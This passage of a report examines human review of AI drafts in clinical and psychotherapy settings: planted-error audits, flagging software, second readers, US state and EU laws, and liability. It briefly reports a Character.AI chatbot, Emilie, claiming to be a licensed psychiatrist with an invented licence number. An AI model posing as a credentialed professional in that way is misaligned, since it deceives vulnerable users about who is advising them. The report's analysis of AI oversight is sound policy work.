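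If one draft in 200 is faulty, a clinic would have to add about 21 deliberately faulty drafts to every 200 real ones so that one in ten drafts the reviewer sees is faulty. Reviewers would have about a tenth more to read, and the software must make sure that no planted draft reaches a patient. None of these experiments used AI-written text, so a clinic that tries this should measure whether its reviewers also catch more real errors.

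### Sources, caseloads and second readers

AI systems can give reasons for their answers, which is different from citing sources. In the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments. But an AI can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

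A source could work better because the reviewer can compare it with the draft. The same review reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. A link to the potassium result, or to the minute of a recording where a mother mentions suicide, shortens the check. This is a good reason to expect sources to help, but none of the experiments above tested them with reviewers of sensitive answers. Sources also can't reveal omissions, such as a question the AI didn't ask, because there is nothing to link to.

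The evidence for caseload limits is indirect. Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger, but it came from a time limit on each image, not a longer queue. No trial appears to have given reviewers of AI drafts different caseloads and counted the errors they missed. A clinic could easily do this by varying the number of drafts per shift and planting the same errors in each shift.

Extra reviewers help only if the right rule combines their decisions. If each reviewer catches a third of the errors, as the physicians did with planted errors in portal replies, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three catches only 26%, which is worse than one reviewer. Letting any one of them stop a draft raises this to 70%, but again causes more false alarms. Epping and colleagues found that majority voting also did worse in real data. When a tenth of the cells were cancerous, individual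 students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes missed even more. People who learn from the same stream of harmless cases make the same mistake, so their errors are not independent.

A second reader who differs from the first should add more than a similar one, just as psychiatrists with different outlooks notice different faults in a reply. The second reader could also be an AI model. When Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another, teams of models from different companies did better than models from one provider checking their own work, as long as a strong model reviewed last. Using AI defeats part of the purpose of having a person check, but an AI reviewer doesn't get tired.

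### Sending reviewers only the doubtful drafts

Software can also flag suspicious drafts so that the reviewer reads only those. Suppose five of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the software flags 50 drafts, including four of the faulty ones. Then 8% of the drafts she reads are faulty instead of 0.5%, so she has far more reason to read carefully, and she has 950 fewer drafts to read. But the fifth faulty draft goes out unread.

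A milder version flags doubtful answers but leaves every answer with the reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show how much each aid contributed, because the group saw both. It is still the best direct evidence that a remedy helps physicians who receive faulty AI advice. A green light on a wrong answer would presumably make physicians less careful.

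Reviewing only flagged cases misses any type of error the software can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated how many jurisdictions in the United States would reduce their food benefit payment errors to a target. If the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, 21 would succeed by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 27 by also reviewing some of the others in the ordinary way. If it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25, so ordinary review made up for much of what the AI missed. These are modelled results about money, not patients, but the same logic applies to a detector that catches wrong doses but not missing questions.

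A clinic that uses software to flag drafts for review should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged ones. As with checking a sample of prescription renewals, this would rarely protect an individual patient, but it could eventually reveal a type of error that the software misses.

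## Whom does the law require to review, and who answers for a mistake?

Several American states now require human review of AI in psychotherapy. Their laws usually specify a licensed profession and a duty, such as "review and approval", but let clinics decide how much time the reviewer gets and how to detect errors the reviewer misses. European rules set more requirements for the reviewer's training and authority, but the most detailed of them don't apply yet.

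### What a therapist has to do in each state

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), in force since 12 August, lets an AI propose a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. But the AI may engage in "therapeutic communication", which includes offering empathy to someone in distress, only while the therapist, the client and the AI interact in real time, so reviewing the conversation afterwards is not enough. Silent live monitoring probably isn't enough either, because the definition requires "active participation" between the client and the therapist. The internists who watched AMIE's chats out of the patient's sight would probably not have met this requirement if the chats had been psychotherapy.

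| State | AI proposes a treatment plan | AI talks with the client as a therapist would | Sanction in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Allowed if the therapist reviews and approves it | Only with the therapist taking part live | Professional discipline |
| Illinois | Allowed if the therapist reviews and approves it | Barred | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Rhode Island | AI may not "determine" the plan | Allowed within an established relationship, with consent | Named penalties only for breaches of confidentiality |
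| Nevada | Barred | Barred | Discipline for therapists, up to $15,000 per violation for AI companies |
| Utah | No rule in the chatbot law | Allowed if the chatbot discloses that it is an AI | Fine of up to $2,500 per violation for the supplier |

Maine follows Colorado on treatment plans (The National Law Review, 2026). Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Maine Legislature, 2026) in April. Since 14 July, therapists there have had to take full responsibility for an AI's interactions and outputs, according to the law firm Orrick. In testimony to the Maine Legislature, the bill's strictest rules were said to cover the tasks that depend most on a professional's training, such as planning treatment.

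Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, has a similar rule on treatment plans but also forbids therapists to let an AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if they check the result. The act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so its limits on how professionals use AI don't, on their face, bind psychiatrists.

How Rhode Island's rule applies depends on the meaning of the word "determine". The General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) has no exception for plans that a therapist has approved, and Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) describes the rule as a strict prohibition. A therapist who rewrote an AI's draft could still reasonably argue that she determined the plan herself. The argument would be much weaker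 if she approved the draft unchanged in ten seconds. The act exempts approved research and tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

The same act also addresses clients who use a chatbot on their own initiative. If a client mentions it, the therapist may discuss it with her, and is responsible for monitoring the client's safety and intervening when necessary. A psychologist whose fifteen-year-old patient shows her a conversation with ChatGPT may therefore have a legal duty to review it, even though the conversation has already taken place and neither the psychologist nor her clinic chose the product.

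Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) limits therapists to administrative uses of AI, such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes. Therapists must independently check the accuracy of anything it produces for billing or notes. The law also bars public schools from using AI to perform a counsellor's mental health duties. This could affect a chatbot like Alongside, which teaches students to cope with low moods, depending on whether a court thinks it does a counsellor's job or supplements it.

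The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) lets a company offer a mental health chatbot if the chatbot discloses that it is an AI before first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The law doesn't require anyone to review the conversations, but a company gains a defence against certain licensing charges if it files a safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot, how the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and how it tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would. That last standard is demanding, and the state does not specify how a company should measure the risk of ordinary therapy.

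Lawyers disagree on whether Colorado bans AI therapy chatbots. The Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, counts Colorado among five states that banned them in 2026. According to the National Law Review, Colorado only forbids companies to present a chatbot as a therapist. The statute supports the second reading. It exempts tools for mood monitoring and safety planning, as long as they don't diagnose or treat a disorder and they disclose that they don't replace clinical care. A Colorado therapist can therefore recommend an app that helps a suicidal client write a safety plan without human supervision.

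State laws on psychotherapy mostly don't cover general chatbots either. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and Nevada's ban covers systems "specifically programmed" to provide care. These laws therefore require a reviewer in the clinic, but generally not for the many distressed people who use ChatGPT at home.

### One questionnaire under three laws

Suppose a clinic asks a new client to fill in an online questionnaire about mood and sleep. An AI scores the answers, writes that the client appears severely depressed and suggests twelve weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. A therapist opens the file the next morning.

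In Colorado, the therapist can use all of this. The law lists intake questionnaires among the tasks AI may support, and she can adopt the suggested plan once she has reviewed and approved it. The clinic would have a problem if the AI also chatted with the client about her answers. A reply such as "that sounds exhausting" offers empathy to someone in distress, so the therapist would have to be taking part at the time.

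She could approve the plan in Illinois too, but the sentence about severe depression may be illegal there, because an AI that writes it has arguably detected a mental state. The clinic might have the software only add up the points and leave the interpretation to her. The distinction is slight, because the standard scoring guide for the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire already labels 20 points or more as severe. The act doesn't define "detect", so a cautious clinic would ask a lawyer before buying the software.

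A Nevada therapist would have to write the treatment plan herself. She could let an AI store and organise the client's answers, but not suggest a course of treatment, because that is not an administrative task. *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the state's association of social workers, NASW Nevada, nevertheless lists "research or idea generation" among the permitted uses. The statute's examples don't include it, though the list is open-ended. A therapist who asks a chatbot for treatment ideas is relying on the association's reading of the law.

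Clients in Nevada get a plan that a therapist has thought through from the start, if they can find a therapist with time to do it. Clients in Colorado may get a plan sooner, but their protection depends on a reviewer's approval, and physicians in the patient-message simulation approved most of the faulty drafts. Nobody has compared how clients fare under the two rules.

### California's fight over routine sign-off

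California nearly joined the states that require approval. Lawmakers passed Senate Bill 903 by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

The bill had already become more permissive as it moved through the legislature. The June version barred AI outright from detecting emotions or judging how urgently somebody needed therapy, according to the analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), allowed both with a licensed professional's review and approval. It also let software score a standard questionnaire without prior approval, as long as the software passed the score to a professional and did not use it to decide how urgent the case was.

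Supporters wanted a professional to approve these decisions because clinics had already handed some of them to software. Benjamin Eichert of the National Union of Healthcare Workers, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that AI had spread fastest in intake and triage. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist and union member, said in a statement from Senator Padilla's office that staff had already seen AI recommend the wrong type of treatment. Associations of psychologists and family therapists also sponsored the bill.

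The opponents included hospitals, the technology industry and the California Medical Association. They mainly complained that clinicians would have to keep signing off on routine AI activity during a staff shortage. Newsom accepted this argument, objecting in his veto message, quoted by The National Law Review, that the bill would restrict the tools clinicians could use, for example by making them directly approve routine screening results. The Maine Psychological Association had made a related argument against Maine's bill, the Sun Journal reported. The association's president said that psychologists' code of ethics already covered their use of AI and that more restrictions could worsen the shortage.

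The bottleneck argument is weaker than it sounds for screening. At one minute each, approving a thousand screening results would take about 17 hours, compared with 170 to 250 hours for the phone calls that Kaiser's therapists used to make. A clinic that can't spare one minute per patient at intake is unlikely to have much time for treatment. But a one-minute approval is worth much less than a call, because the clinician sees only the ticked boxes and the software's conclusion. The governor was probably right that many of these approvals would be a formality. That could be a reason to drop the approval or to put more into it, and his veto dropped it for now.

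It is unclear whether the bill would have covered Kaiser's questionnaire, which the union's complaint had made the best-known example. The bill defined AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output. A form that uses a fixed table to match point totals to referrals may not infer anything.

Newsom did sign Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. With limited exceptions, it bars health facilities from letting AI independently perform the functions of a licensed professional. Clinicians who use AI decision support must exercise independent professional judgement, according to Holland & Knight. They do not have to approve each screening result separately. The law is more workable than SB 903 but harder to enforce, because a regulator can more easily check whether a therapist approved a plan than whether she exercised independent judgement.

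An older California rule also gives clinics a reason to settle for a weak review. When a clinic sends a patient an AI-generated message about her health, it must say that an AI wrote it and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out this notice if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. A patient may therefore receive a faulty AI draft that a hurried physician approved, with no warning that an AI wrote it.

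### Competence, training and authority in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty of human oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would break Article 26 if it gave this job to a clerk who wasn't allowed to reject a recommendation, even if the clerk read each case carefully.

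These duties come much closer than the American laws do to the conditions Sterz and colleagues set out, particularly access to the facts and the power to change the outcome. "Support" could include enough time, but the act sets no caseload limit. A regulator or court would have to decide whether two minutes per case is enough.

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, which leaves out many of the tools that people use for sensitive questions.

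| System | Do Articles 14 and 26 cover it? |
|---|---|
| AI that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses | Generally yes, as a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Chatbot sold as a treatment for depression | Generally yes, for the same reason |
| Software that triages emergency patients or emergency calls | Yes, the act lists it |
| Software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits or services | Yes, the act lists it |
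| Risk score for reports of child abuse | Unclear; no listed use plainly fits |
| AI drafts of replies to patients | Depends on whether the software is meant to inform diagnosis or treatment |
| AI notes of a social worker's visit | Usually not |
| School software that scans for signs of self-harm | Probably not |
| General chatbot that people ask about suicide | Not for that reason alone |

The companies and schools that send alerts about teenagers would therefore mostly fall outside the act's rules on competent reviewers. Legislators based the act's list of high-risk uses on decisions that institutions make about people, such as whether to accept an application, and a teenager confiding in a chatbot isn't subject to such a decision.

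The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus amendments of 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the act's direct requirements, as part of a revision of the device rules. If legislators accept this, any equivalent protection would have to come from the device rules.

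Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. European data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

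The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. An agency that scored families for a European child protection service would have to ask how closely call workers followed the score. In Allegheny County, staff closed about a third of the reports the tool labelled mandatory, which suggests they didn't simply obey it. A court might still think the label carried a lot of weight, because workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

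Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and whoever judges this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Since February 2026, British organisations have been freer to automate significant decisions, as long as they inform the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so the change matters less to clinics and social services than to lenders.

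None of this helps much with a false sentence in a case note, because a note isn't a decision. But both versions of the GDPR require organisations to keep personal data accurate, and people can ask them to correct errors. A mother could use this right if an AI-written note falsely records that she talked about suicide. She would need to see the note first, and if the council had deleted the recording, she would have only her own account to dispute a note the social worker had signed.

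### Reviewer, employer or developer

If an AI's mistake injures a patient, a court may hold more than one party liable. The clinician who approved the AI's answer can be liable for negligence if a reasonably careful colleague would have caught the error. Her employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence, and can also be at fault itself, for instance for giving her more answers than she could review carefully. The developer may be liable for a defective product or for misleading customers about what the product can do. Licensing boards can discipline the clinician even if nobody sues.

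State laws on psychotherapy differ on who is responsible for AI. An Illinois therapist who uses AI for support must take "full responsibility" for the AI's interactions and outputs. In Rhode Island, a therapist is responsible for her clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". The marketing rules in Colorado's statute do not make clinicians liable for defects attributable to the developer or deployer, which the statute leaves to consumer protection law.

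Rhode Island's distinction between a vendor's output and a therapist's clinical judgement is attractive but hard to apply in a real case. Suppose an AI's session notes omit a client's remark that she has been saving up tablets. Under that distinction, the therapist isn't responsible for the omission because it is the vendor's output. But the therapist was in the session, signed the notes and used them to plan the next month's treatment, all of which is clinical judgement. Once a therapist relies on an output, her lawyer will find it difficult to separate it from her own judgement.

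In ordinary negligence cases, the incentives may favour agreeing with the AI. Kevin Tobia and two co-authors tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, they judged the physician less harshly if she had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect her. The participants read short scenarios and did not hear from lawyers or expert witnesses, as jurors would at a trial. Still, a physician who expects jurors to react this way has one more reason to leave a plausible AI draft unchanged.

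Developers have had some success arguing that their chatbots are not a professional service, but that argument is under pressure. In January 2026, families settled five lawsuits over suicides and severe mental health crises among teenagers who had used Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. The plaintiffs complained that the product had no clinical escalation protocol, no verified age check and no message to parents when a minor talked about self-harm, in effect treating the missing reviewer as a product defect. Settlements don't establish fault, and a company may settle a case it expects to win. But a federal judge in Florida had already allowed product liability claims in one of the cases to proceed in 2025, so the companies had reason to worry about a trial.

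Pennsylvania used licensing law instead. On 1 May 2026 its State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over a chatbot called Emilie. According to the complaint, Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to do psychiatric assessments. Holland & Knight calls this the first action by a state medical board to allege that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation. The company replies that its characters are fictional and its site carries disclaimers, but in many states using a protected title can be enough to break the law.

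The case shows a difficulty with relying on licensing boards. A board can suspend a psychiatrist, order her to retrain or publish a finding against her, but these sanctions have no obvious equivalent for Emilie. The board therefore has to pursue the company, and even if the company withdraws one character, users can create others.

Adding reviewers may also increase a company's legal risk. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely on the fact that OpenAI's staff had seen the alleged shooter's messages. A company that had never looked could have denied knowing about them. If courts punish companies only for what their reviewers saw, they will encourage companies to review less. The January filings give companies a reason to review more, because they treated the failure to look as the fault.

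Europe's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless, and courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult. A patient can therefore sue the developer as well as her doctor, but this won't help her much if the developer's instructions told the doctor to check every output and the court accepts that as an adequate safeguard.

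### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this worry its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the person nearest a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, abruptly leaving a confused crew in control, and many accounts of the disaster focused on the pilots' errors.

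A therapist in a busy clinic could end up in the same position. Suppose she sees eight clients a day and has three minutes to check each AI-written note. One note says a client denied suicidal thoughts, when he had said "not today". She signs it, and he is badly hurt that weekend. Her signature is on the file, so the board can easily open a case against her. The manager who set the schedule may hold no licence, and the developer can point to a manual that tells users to check every note. British social workers already describe themselves as solely responsible for errors made by software they did not choose and cannot test.

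Sterz and colleagues would say that a reviewer isn't morally to blame for an error she lacked the means to catch. The law may not excuse her, since she had the power to refuse to sign and a board could reasonably ask why she didn't. She may lose her job if she refuses too often, but boards tend to see the signature and not the conversation with her manager.

There is still a serious argument for naming a professional. Gretchen Rydin, who sponsored Colorado's law, emphasised to Digital Health Insights (2026) that a licensed human must provide all psychotherapy. Clients can find that person, ask her why she chose a treatment and complain to her board. She has training, usually insurance, and a licence to lose, which gives her a reason to read carefully. Without her, an injured client may face a company whose terms of service describe the chatbot as entertainment. Emilie's licence number was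 invented, so there was no licence holder to hold to account.

Both arguments can be right, because a professional can be held responsible along with others. Her share of the responsibility should match what she controlled. She controls whether she reads the note and what she does about a warning sign. Her employer controls the queue, and the developer decides how the software handles an unclear sentence. The threat of discipline might make her read more carefully if she has ten minutes, but if she has thirty seconds it can't do much, except perhaps lead her to refuse to use the software.

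Reviewers and employers would both benefit from better records. A log showing that a therapist approved 60 notes in six seconds each would look terrible for her, but it would look worse for the clinic if it also showed that the clinic gave every therapist the same queue and ignored their complaints. Holland & Knight warns companies that review which is "nominal, delayed or incapable of changing the recommendation" may not protect them, and says regulators look for documented, independent judgement. Utah's agreements with companies that let AI renew prescriptions waive only certain licensing rules and do not protect anyone from malpractice claims.

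SB 903 would have written part of this division into law. If an employer required a therapist to use an AI tool, the bill would have protected her from discipline for a violation that resulted solely from a feature outside her control. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the AI lawfully and directing staff to use it lawfully. Few people mentioned this clause in the argument about bottlenecks, and the veto blocked it along with the sign-off rule. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, has promised to reintroduce the legislation in the session that opens on 7 December.
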